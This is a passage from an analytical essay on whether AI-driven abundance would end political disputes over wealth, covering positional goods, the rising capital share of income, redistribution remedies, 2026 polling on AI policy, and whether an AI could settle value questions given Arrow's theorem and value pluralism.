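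A defender of the abundance argument can fairly answer that robots could dig more lakes and that faster transport would bring more shoreline within reach. People also want different things, and some would hate living by a lake. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods have an inherently limited supply but thinks Hirsch took the idea in "a needlessly gloomy direction." This seems right about places to live but less convincing about rank. Hirsch's son Donald recalls on the University of Ferrara page that when MIT put its course materials online for free, it emphasized that this was not the same as an MIT education. An AI tutor could give everyone the teaching, but employers could still use the degree to pick a few of the many people who had learned the same things.

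Some people also seem to value a thing more because others can't have it. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes experiments he ran with Kristóf Madarász in which people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others couldn't get it. The product was identical and the buyers were anonymous, so they weren't paying to impress anybody. In later experiments with art prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent, compared with 21 percent for one made by AI. Bidding for a print in an experiment is very different from fighting over taxes, but the results suggest that some of the demand for scarce things is demand for scarcity itself, which more production can't satisfy.

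Political power is the clearest example of a good that AI cannot multiply. A country has one head of government, and if some people's votes count for more, everyone else's count for less. Hassabis conceded that people would probably keep competing for power even after competition for resources had ended.

AI could also make new resources worth owning, including the asteroids that Hassabis hopes to mine. The philosopher William MacAskill worries that such resources will go to whichever country or company grabs them first, a rule he calls "seizers keepers." In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib reply that the first owners need not remain dominant, because trade moves resources to whoever can make the best use of them. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

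That is a good answer to the fear that one company would control an industry forever, but a weaker one to the question of who gets rich, since buyers have to pay the first owner. Rockefeller's fortune grew after the American government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, because he held shares in all the pieces. Goldstein and Salib also rely on democracies to break up companies that become too powerful and to tax the rich to help the poor. Their optimism therefore depends on the politics of distribution continuing and going well.

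### Who owns the machines

Perhaps people could accept losing a bidding war for a lake. Ownership is a bigger problem for the abundance argument, because AI could make almost everyone's income depend on it. Today, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers as wages, and the rest to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings, land and companies.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel, explains why the division of income between workers and owners has been fairly stable. Capital has always needed workers to use it. When the rich accumulate more hammers, each hammer earns less, while people who can use one become more valuable, so wages rise and the owners' share stops growing. But if robots can swing the hammers, each new machine stays useful however many there already are, and the owners' share of income rises toward 100 percent.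 The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the fortunes of the rich tend to outgrow everyone else's. Trammell and Patel conclude that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

A bakery's staff can press for a bigger share of a good year's profits because the owner can't bake without them. Once robots do the baking, the bread may be excellent and almost free, but the former employees get no share of the profits unless they own part of the business or the state taxes it on their behalf.

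Few people own much. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1 percent of households hold 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that households own, and the poorest half hold 1 percent. With full automation and no redistribution, Trammell and Patel think the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, even if the rich saved no more and earned no better returns than anyone else. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

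Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out a related argument, that AI would freeze people's wealth rankings. Nobody could rise by working or starting a business, and everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Even if every household became a thousand times richer, none would overtake another, and the result at the lake would be permanent.

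Several people have challenged these forecasts. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, points out that Trammell and Patel implicitly assume the world will go on supporting human life. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the owners' share could rise a lot, perhaps to 70 or 80 percent, but doubts that it would reach 100. For that to happen, owners would have to find it worthwhile to keep adding machines forever. Savers might want a return of 3 percent a year, and AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value each year, because the fast progress that helps machines replace workers also makes older machines obsolete sooner. Every additional machine would then have to earn more than 33 percent a year, no matter how many already existed.

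Imas thinks people will keep paying for human company and attention. He notes that Starbucks tried to automate more of its work, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people can spend more on teachers, nurses, therapists and others whose presence is part of what they sell, so wages would shrink as a share of income but not disappear.

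Trammell expects something different. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian of the distant past predicting how a much richer society would spend its money. That person might have assumed that people would get their fill of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend the rest on singers. Instead, people invented a huge range of other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Imas told Patel that nobody has the data to settle the question.

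Neither answer gives the abundance argument much support. If Albrecht is right and the owners' share stops at 70 percent, it will still be about twice what it is now, and who owns the machines will matter more than ever. People have also long worried that machines could make a country richer and its workers poorer. Krugman recounts that the economist David Ricardo came to believe during the Industrial Revolution that this was possible, and that economists still debate whether he was right about his own time.

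Redistribution could prevent this, and abundance would make it easier in one respect. A common argument against high taxes is that people won't work hard or start companies unless they can keep most of what they earn. Trammell and Patel observe that this argument loses its force once machines do the work. That would remove a major reason for opposing redistribution, and it is the strongest support in their essay for the view that the old dispute will fade.

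But redistribution gets harder in practice. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that modern tax systems rely mainly on labor income, so governments could lose revenue "precisely when the need for redistribution is greatest." Trammell and Patel recommend a steep global tax on capital, because owners could otherwise build robot factories wherever taxes were lowest, perhaps even at sea or in space.

Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers as long as they still earned wages. Savers who want a 3 percent return after tax would save less until machines became scarce enough to earn that much again. With fewer machines, workers would produce and earn less. Owners couldn't avoid a worldwide tax by moving their capital, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

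A society would also have to choose what to hand out. Imas told Patel that people who rely on a government check for their basic needs are at the mercy of whoever is in power. Giving them shares in companies would make them owners instead, but somebody would have to choose the companies, some of which might fail.

### If everyone has enough

Even if people still bid for the lake and argue over the tax on robots, a defender of the abundance argument can say that much less would be at stake. The best reason to think so comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that what matters morally is whether each person has enough. If everyone did, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others."

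Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource to survive, when only forty units exist. If they shared equally, each would get four units and all ten would die, while unequal shares could save eight. He concluded that equality has no moral importance in itself. He thought that people who say inequality outrages them are usually troubled because some people have too little, rather than because some have less than others.

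In a world of AI abundance, a family outbid for a lakeside house would still have a good home and excellent medical care. Voters whose party lost an election over tax rates would not have to worry about getting insulin for a child. People might still care intensely about the result, as they do about football, but they would have less reason to fear one another. The abundance argument can probably establish no more than this, but it would be a large gain, because conflicts over necessities such as food have killed far more people than conflicts over luxuries.

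One difficulty is that what people consider enough tends to rise. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the Greeks and Romans lived very comfortably without linen, but that a day laborer in his own time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Most people in rich countries would now say the same about a mobile phone, which was a luxury forty years ago. The economist Richard Layard, whom Shaharit quotes, found that people become happier when they get richer compared with others, but that Western societies have not become happier as they have grown richer. Other economists dispute this. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2008 that people in richer countries report more satisfaction with life, even when comparing countries well above the level of basic needs.

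The philosopher Paula Casal raised a different objection in 2007. If everyone already has enough and a windfall arrives, it still seems unfair to give all of it to the people who already have the most. The objection applies to AI because most of the wealth its builders promise would be a windfall of this kind. Frankfurt himself acknowledged that inequality can do harm in other ways, for instance by giving the rich too much political influence. The idea of having enough, which makes sense for food, is hard to apply to influence over how a country is run.

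### What richer societies argue about

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart spent nearly fifty years studying what people care about once they feel secure. He theorized that people give the highest priority to whatever was scarce while they were growing up. In surveys, he asked people to choose the two most important goals from a list of four: maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech. He called those who chose order and prices materialists, and those who chose a greater say and free speech postmaterialists.

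In 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in the six West European countries Inglehart surveyed. By 2006 the two groups were about equal in size, mostly because people who had grown up in postwar prosperity had replaced their elders. He found that this shift led parties and voters to argue more about the environment, abortion, the position of women, gay rights and immigration. Cheaper goods don't resolve any of these disputes. If AI makes people more secure than any generation before them, his theory predicts more conflict of this kind.

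Later research supports part of this. Amory Gethin, Clara Martínez-Toledano and Thomas Piketty (2022) studied elections in 21 Western democracies between 1948 and 2020. In the 1950s and 1960s, people with less education and people with lower incomes tended to vote for the left. By the 2010s, highly educated people had moved to the left, as one would expect if values had become more important. But people with high incomes still tended to vote for the right, so the division over money had survived alongside the new one.

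Other findings are less favorable to Inglehart. In *Cultural Backlash* (2019), he and Pippa Norris attributed the rise of authoritarian populism largely to older and more conservative voters who resented the new values. Armin Schäfer (2022) reanalyzed the data and found much smaller differences between generations than this explanation requires. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2018) found that British regions with more competition from Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union. A dispute argued in terms of nation and identity can therefore result in good part from lost jobs.

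Inglehart himself applied his theory to AI in the last chapter of *Cultural Evolution* (2018). He accepted that it could make rich societies richer, but he expected nearly all the gains to go to a small group at the top unless governments intervened. He thought the main economic conflict would then be between that group and everyone else.

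## Will everyone come to support the same policies?

Abundance may leave people with plenty to fight over, but they could still stop fighting if they came to agree, as Amodei expects. His convergence argument has four steps:

1. AI causes very fast growth together with large job losses.
2. Almost everyone can see that this is happening.
3. Almost everyone therefore accepts that the state must act.
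4. Differences between the parties fade, at least on this subject.

Amodei defends the first step at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published six days after the Davos interview. He thinks growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible, and that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei doubts they can move as easily this time, because AI will also be good at whatever new jobs appear. A graduate shut out of law can usually try finance or consulting, which call for similar general abilities, but AI may disrupt all three at once.

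Suppose he is right, and robots have put all ten employees of the bakery out of work while the owner's profits have tripled. Everyone in town agrees that this is a disaster for the staff and that the government has to do something. One neighbor wants to tax the owner and send the former employees monthly checks. Another thinks the checks would destroy their self-respect, and wants the town to hire them to look after old people. A third wants to cut taxes and regulations to give other businesses a reason to hire them. All three agree on the facts and want the government to act, but they could easily vote for three different parties.

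People may also recognize a problem without changing their politics. In three experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation was affecting jobs. They became more convinced that it threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, trade and immigration didn't change. Climate change is also a discouraging precedent, because Republicans and Democrats moved further apart on it as the scientific evidence became stronger. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright found in *A Widening Gap* (2008) that in the late 1990s about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought global warming had already begun to have effects. Ten years later, about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two fifths of Republicans.

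Unemployment is much harder to ignore than a small rise in the average temperature, and losing a job to automation is very different from reading about it in a survey. The Great Depression is therefore a better test.

### One depression, three remedies

In the winter of 1932–33, unemployment was nearly as high among Swedish union members as among American workers, and Germany had about six million unemployed. Everyone in these countries knew something had gone wrong, and within six months of each other all three got new governments that believed the state should put people to work.

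Roosevelt's New Deal hired millions of Americans for public works, and a 1935 law protected workers' right to form unions and bargain with their employers. In Sweden, the Social Democrats had no majority, so in May 1933 they made a deal with the farmers' party, though neither had persuaded the other. The farmers accepted public works at ordinary wages, and in exchange the Social Democrats accepted higher food prices, which hurt their own voters.

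Hitler's government also spent heavily on public works, and then on weapons. But in the same month as the Swedish deal, it seized the offices of the German trade unions and arrested many of their leaders. By July it had banned every other party. Germany was the only one of the three countries where party differences disappeared, and its government used force to end them.

Ideology also affected how politicians understood the slump. In *The Social Democratic Moment* (1998), the political scientist Sheri Berman compares the Swedish and German Social Democrats, sister parties that faced the same depression. Early in 1932 the German unions proposed a large public works program, and the party's leaders turned it down, partly because their main economic thinker was a Marxist who believed a capitalist crisis had to run its course. The Swedish party had already given up that belief and campaigned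 on public works that year.

Evidence from longer periods gives Amodei's view more support. American Republicans eventually accepted much of the New Deal, and in 1954 President Eisenhower wrote privately that any party that tried to abolish social security and unemployment insurance would not be heard of again. That acceptance took about twenty years, though, and the parties have argued ever since about how generous the programs should be.

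Agreement came far more quickly in the pandemic. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a law that sent most American adults $1,200. A year later, after a Democrat had become president, no Republican in Congress voted for the law that sent most of them another $1,400. By then Republicans could reasonably say that the emergency was passing. Permanent job losses from AI would remove that objection, but the payments would then be permanent too, and conservatives have much stronger reasons to oppose permanent payments than temporary ones.

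### The remedies on offer

Amodei writes that progressive taxation is the natural response to a huge economy with high inequality. The tax could be general or aimed at AI companies. He tells the world's billionaires that if they don't support a good version of the tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob." He expects personal fortunes to reach well into the trillions of dollars, and says that today's debates about tax policy "simply won't apply" then.

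But elsewhere in the essay he criticizes "poorly designed wealth taxes," so he is taking a side in one of today's debates. He also concedes a good deal by distinguishing good versions from bad ones, because a mob and a billionaire who both favor taxing the rich but want very different taxes haven't reached the agreement that the fourth step requires. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, but Amodei regards these remedies mainly as ways to buy time.

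In April 2026 OpenAI published a longer list of ideas. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), it includes taxes on automated labor, safety nets that expand automatically, a public wealth fund, and trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay. The Decoder reports that it also includes higher taxes on top earners' capital gains (profits from selling investments). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as exploratory and invites people to "choose among" them "through the democratic process," so OpenAI evidently expects people to want different things.

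The main remedies differ in who pays for them, who owns the AI companies afterward and who makes the decisions:

| Remedy | Who pays | Who owns the AI companies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive taxes | People with high incomes or large fortunes | Private shareholders | Legislators decide how to spend the money |
| Tax on AI companies | Their shareholders, and perhaps their customers | Private shareholders | Legislators decide how to spend the money |
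| Public wealth fund | AI companies, taxpayers or both | Private shareholders and the fund | Managers choose investments, and citizens spend the payments |
| Shorter week at full pay | Employers, unless the state helps them | Private shareholders | Employers, unions or legislators set the hours |
| Basic income | Taxpayers | Private shareholders | Recipients decide how to spend it |
| Job guarantee | Taxpayers | Private shareholders | Officials choose the work |
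| Public ownership | Taxpayers if the state buys the companies, shareholders if it seizes them | The state, or all citizens equally | Whoever the state appoints |

These differences would matter a lot to one of the former bakers. A basic income would let her spend her days as she liked, but a later government could cut it. A guaranteed job would give her somewhere to go in the morning, but an official would decide what she did there. A shorter week would not help her, since she has already lost her job, although it might have saved a colleague's.

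Some of the remedies can be combined, and a tax on AI companies could pay for several of the others. But even when everybody accepts a remedy, people can still disagree about a lot. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and hardly any politician there wants to abolish it. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap. Two years later Mike Dunleavy was elected governor after promising to restore the full dividend, and the legislature has argued about the amount nearly every year since.

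### The reception of OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's document is a fairly good test of the convergence argument because it takes the job losses seriously and offers something to almost everyone. The reactions to it followed familiar political lines.

The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* (2026) argues that OpenAI isn't sincere about the higher taxes and safety net it proposes. The left-leaning magazine doesn't object much to the policies themselves, which it compares to the platform of a "softly left-wing congressional candidate." But AI companies spend millions of dollars on politics, and the magazine finds it hard to imagine their lobbyists fighting for social democratic programs. It also points out that the proposed "right to AI," which would treat access to AI as a necessity, would help OpenAI find more paying customers.

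McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, an article for a taxpayers' group, objects to the policies themselves. He thinks OpenAI wants the state to manage, fund and direct innovation. He notes that the word "we" appears 18 times in the document, and argues that a democratic government always acts for a temporary coalition rather than a single "we." That coalition may be only 50.1 percent of the people, he argues, and the government forces everyone else to obey. Because people disagree, he wants to leave most questions to families, churches and businesses. His description of politics directly challenges the fourth step, and a reader can accept it while rejecting his conclusion.

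The two critics also disagree with OpenAI about the technology. McGarry calls AI a revolution but compares it to cars and electricity, and The New Republic mocks the idea that superintelligence is imminent. So they haven't accepted the first step either, and Amodei could reasonably say they would think differently after ten million layoffs.

But people who expect disruption also disagree about policy. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* predicts that most wealth will go to whoever owns the robots, and welcomes the public fund for that reason. Semafor reported that Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group that calls AI a new class divide, dismissed the idea that basic income is the answer.

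### Politics in 2026

According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, both Republican and Democratic candidates campaigned on AI issues: job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers.

The Trump administration also changed its approach to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the president signed an executive order against "burdensome" state AI rules in December 2025. In September 2026, he signed an accord in which AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

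This is a large change for nine months and the best political evidence for convergence so far, but the convergence is on safety. An auditor can check whether a company is handling a dangerous model carefully, but has no say in who gets the profits from it. Amodei's prediction at Davos was about sharing the gains, so the accord doesn't support it.

Agreement on safety has limits too. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing of the most advanced models and let the government block risky training. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had backed his call for a slowdown two months earlier. But David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry gets the government to write rules that suit it, often by keeping out competitors. Sacks's suspicion has some basis, since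 large companies do sometimes benefit from rules that small ones can't afford to follow. Free-market conservatives have long said the same about regulation of many other industries.

Anthropic also faced criticism from the other side. In October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already there. It would also have overridden some state laws, which raised the old American dispute over federal and state power.

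Democrats then won both houses of Congress. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though such laws would still need Trump's signature. If the parties had already converged, the result would have mattered much less.

### What voters want

Ordinary Americans agree more than their politicians do. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79 percent expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. That is close to what the second step requires, but Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they worry about their own work. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, found that about half of working Democrats were at least somewhat worried about losing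 their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with less than a third of working Republicans.

Three other 2026 polls allow a comparison by party. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) includes a March survey of 6,594 people, grouped by their 2024 vote. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 adults its question about regulation again in June and July. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in September, asked about safety and the president's policy.

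| View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | June–July, 1,320 people |
| Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | September, 1,007 people |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | September, 1,007 people |
| Government should first create good jobs for displaced workers | 57% | 51% | March, 6,594 people |
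| Government should first give people money | 21% | 13% | March, 6,594 people |
| Government should not intervene | 8% | 22% | March, 6,594 people |
| Tax the companies that profit most from AI | 47% | 50% | March, 6,594 people |
| Tax fortunes above $50 million instead | 33% | 20% | March, 6,594 people |

These figures may lend Amodei some support. Even among Trump voters, fewer than a quarter want the government to stay out, and Trump voters favor a tax on AI companies about as much as Harris voters do. The share of Republicans who think the government has done too little to regulate AI also rose from 53 to 58 percent between Annenberg's two surveys, though a change of that size could be due to chance.

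The agreement on taxes is weaker than it looks. Blue Rose Research asked people which of two taxes they would prefer if the government funded a program for displaced workers, with no option to reject both. It also tests political messages for their effect on support for Democrats, so it has an interest in finding a popular one. When it asked whether companies should pay for the jobs that AI eliminates and accept limits on their profits, 64 percent of Harris voters and 46 percent of Trump voters agreed.

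Wording matters even more for basic income. Only 17 percent in the Blue Rose Research poll put direct payments first when they could choose job creation instead. But Data for Progress found 59 percent support for a basic income funded by a tax on AI companies when people could support several programs. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 people could tick as many policies as they liked. Only 8.7 percent ticked "do nothing," but even the most popular policy, a tax on AI companies and data centers paid out to everyone as a dividend, got just 39.9 percent.

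A much larger project, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested 79 economic policies, and 61 still had more supporters than opponents after people read short arguments on both sides. CSAIP wants the gains from AI to reach all Americans, but it says there is "no consensus" about which policies the country needs. People can easily approve of many policies in a survey because they don't have to choose among them or pay for them.

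People also disagree about what the help is for. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a Blue Rose Research poll in which 12,000 people imagined that machines did almost all paid work. The most popular arrangement was for every citizen to own an equal share of the AI systems, and even Trump voters preferred broad sharing to private ownership. But consistent Democratic voters leaned toward a basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and nonvoters preferred a jobs guarantee. Ramamurti favors a jobs guarantee because most people value the dignity of work. But if Amodei is right that AI will eventually be able to do everything, a jobs guarantee would mean paying people to do what machines could do more cheaply.

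Trust in whoever carries out a policy is even more partisan, so agreement that the state should regulate AI can break down when people consider who runs the state. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. The obvious explanation is that a Republican now runs the government. In Annenberg's first survey, 73 percent of Democrats thought Kamala Harris would have done a better job of regulating AI than Trump, and 68 percent of Republicans thought she would have done worse.

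The wish to stay ahead of China also divides people. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to stress keeping the lead.

Opinion varies even more between countries. In the 2016 European Social Survey, support for a basic income ranged from about a third of people in Norway and Switzerland to about four fifths in Lithuania. In June of that year, 77 percent of Swiss voters rejected a basic income in a referendum. Switzerland and Norway are rich and already protect the unemployed well, so people there had less to gain and more to lose from replacing their existing system. These figures predate the current AI boom, which may have changed some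 minds, but countries will still have different welfare systems when AI arrives.

### How far the prediction has come true

By December 2026, Americans of both parties largely agreed that AI threatens jobs and that the government should do something about it. The third step of Amodei's argument is therefore reasonably well supported. The fourth step is not, because Congress had passed no major law to share AI's gains, and voters and politicians were still divided over which remedy they wanted and whom they trusted to run it.

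Amodei's claim about politics can't be tested yet because the growth and unemployment he described at Davos have not arrived. He expected them by 2027 or, failing that, 2028. If they arrive and the parties still fight the 2028 election over whether to tax AI companies, pay a basic income or leave the market alone, his claim will have been wrong. If they don't arrive, his economic forecast will have failed and the political claim will remain untested.

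A permanent law to share the gains, passed with the votes of most members of both parties, would be strong evidence that he was right, especially if it survived the next change of government. The unanimous Senate vote of March 2020 shows that this kind of bipartisan support can form within weeks.

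## Can an AI find the right answer to a political question?

If politicians can't agree on how to share the gains from AI, someone will eventually suggest asking the AI. This is the judgement argument. It assumes that political questions have right answers and that AI can find them better than politics does. Both assumptions are probably true for some political questions, but most political disputes mix those questions with others.

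### Three disagreements about one tax

Suppose a legislature is debating a yearly tax of 2 percent on fortunes above $50 million, with the money going to people who have lost their jobs to AI. The two sides may disagree about a question of fact, which is how much the tax will raise. Supporters expect $300 billion a year, while opponents expect half that because the rich will move their money abroad. AI could narrow this disagreement a great deal by studying every similar tax and keeping a public record of how accurate its forecasts are. Some doubt would remain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the tax. A forecast can also change what it predicts. If a trusted AI announces that the rich will leave, some who had meant to stay may decide to leave too.

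Legislators may also disagree about means. They might all want to restore the former workers' incomes at the lowest cost but favor different taxes. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) compares such questions to arguments between engineers or doctors. An AI that could test thousands of tax designs would probably answer them better than a committee. But somebody has to tell it the whole aim, and people rarely know their whole aim in advance. A wealth tax raises more if inspectors can enter homes to value paintings. A legislator who objects cares about privacy as well as revenue, and the AI can't work out the best tax until someone decides how much privacy a billion dollars is worth.

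Finally, they may disagree about ends. Some people think that anyone who makes a fortune honestly is entitled to keep it. Others think that a fortune made from machines that replaced workers belongs partly to the workers. Facts help when a position rests on a factual belief, so someone who opposes the tax only because they think it would destroy jobs should change their mind if it wouldn't. But how much the tax raises is irrelevant to someone who thinks it is theft.

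*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a real dispute of this kind. In the early 2000s, Americans began to question the rule for allocating donated kidneys, which considered how long patients had waited and how many extra years a transplant would give them. Critics thought it treated older patients unfairly and ignored how urgently some people needed a kidney. Better predictions of survival could not have settled whether a 30-year-old should go ahead of a 65-year-old who had waited longer. After 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups both praised it. AI could surely have shortened the process, but the weights in the formula reflect what people decided was fair.

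### A perfect forecast

In a hypothetical society of three people, Ann, Ben and Carla, an AI perfectly predicts what each person will earn under three policies. They all believe the predictions, so they have no factual disagreements left.

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Carla | Total | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| B | $60,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 | $132,000 | $32,000 |
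| C | $120,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 | $175,000 | $20,000 |

People who agree about every number in the table can still choose different policies. A person who wants strict equality will choose policy A, one who wants the worst-off member to have as much as possible will choose policy B, and one who wants the largest total will choose policy C.

The forecast is still useful. Everyone earns more under B than under A, so many people who initially wanted equal incomes would probably drop A after seeing the figures. The choice between B and C is harder, because moving from B to C gives Ann another $60,000 but costs Ben $5,000 and Carla $12,000.

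One way to make progress is to compare well-being instead of money, since an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. If it is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, the policy with the most well-being is the one whose three incomes have the highest product. With incomes in thousands of dollars, the product is 76,800 for B and 84,000 for C, so C wins narrowly. If the extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much instead of half, B wins.

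An AI could not work out the right figure from people's behavior alone, such as how much they pay for insurance. Carla's choices show how she trades one thing against another in her own life, but not whether $12,000 means more to her than $60,000 means to Ann. Even a perfect measure of well-being would not prove that a society should aim for the largest total.

AI researchers have already faced a small version of this choice. As Tessler and colleagues explain, an early DeepMind system for writing statements that a group could endorse used several rules for combining people's preferences. One counted everyone equally, while another considered only the person who disagreed most. The software could follow either rule, but its designers had to decide which was fair. Adding up how strongly people feel also assumes that those feelings can be compared between people, and it rewards exaggeration.

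### When the majority has no favorite

Perhaps an AI could avoid choosing between values by finding out what most people want. But sometimes there is no such thing. Suppose voters fall into three groups of equal size, which rank three remedies for job losses as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic income | Job guarantee | Public wealth fund |
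| 2 | Job guarantee | Public wealth fund | Basic income |
| 3 | Public wealth fund | Basic income | Job guarantee |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer a basic income to a job guarantee, so the basic income wins that vote by two to one. A job guarantee beats a wealth fund by the same margin, with the votes of groups 1 and 2. But a wealth fund beats a basic income, because groups 2 and 3 prefer it. Whichever policy the government adopts, two thirds of voters would prefer a particular one of the other two.

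The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give a lot of power to whoever sets the agenda. If a legislature votes on two of the remedies and then puts the winner against the third, the third will always win. An AI with every voter's ranking could not find the majority's favorite here, because there isn't one.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. He considered every possible method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and asked for four things that seem reasonable:

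- The method works whatever rankings people hold, and its results are consistent. If the group ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it also ranks X above Z.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's choice between X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of Z.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow's theorem is that no method can satisfy all four conditions. Majority votes between pairs of options fail the first condition, as the cycle shows. An AI that ignored people's rankings and imposed its own would violate the second whenever everyone disagreed with it. More computing power doesn't help, because the theorem is about the rules themselves, regardless of who or what uses them.

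Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone, so an AI that also knew how strongly people felt could escape it, but it would need a scale for comparing Ann's feelings with Carla's. Cycles can't arise when all voters place the options along a single line, such as from less government to more, and prefer whatever is closest to their own position. The middle voter's favorite then beats every other option. A shared left-right scale, which is partly a product of ideology, may therefore help majorities reach decisions. Researchers have found few clear cycles in real elections.

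### Why reasonable people disagree

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that political disagreement is the expected result of free people reasoning in good faith, and does not come mostly from ignorance or selfishness. The evidence is often complicated, and people who accept the same considerations weigh them differently. Terms such as "fair" are vague, and everyone's judgement depends partly on the life they have led. Rawls called the resulting lasting disagreement "reasonable pluralism".

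AI could help people assess complicated evidence, and it might show two people that they mean different things by "fair." But a nurse and a shopkeeper would still lead different lives, so they may well still weigh security against independence differently.

Rawls's point is about people, but Berlin made a more radical claim about values, which would apply even to a perfect reasoner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejected the assumptions that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. He thought that liberty can conflict with equality, and mercy with justice, even when nobody has misunderstood either value, and that there is no common unit for measuring one against the other. A society that gives up some liberty to reduce misery may be right to do so, but on Berlin's view it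 has still lost that liberty and should not pretend to have gained a better kind.

In *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, an extract from the same lecture, Berlin (1958) argued that the opposite belief, that a final solution exists somewhere, was responsible for more slaughter than any other belief.

Berlin believed that some political questions have right answers. He denied the frequent charge of relativism, the view that moral disagreements are matters of taste, like whether to take milk in coffee. He thought human beings share enough basic values to condemn slavery and the Nazi gas chambers, and that the first public duty is to avoid extreme suffering. He would have had a strong reason to reject policy C if $20,000 left Carla hungry, but no formula for choosing between B and C if she could live decently on it.

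### The possibility of moral truth

A defender of the judgement argument can reply that Rawls and Berlin have mistaken the limits of human reasoning for the limits of morality. People disagreed about slavery for thousands of years, and its defenders were wrong all along. Perhaps one side in today's disagreement about inequality is wrong too, and a much better reasoner could tell us which. This reply relies on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about 62 percent accepted or leaned toward that view.

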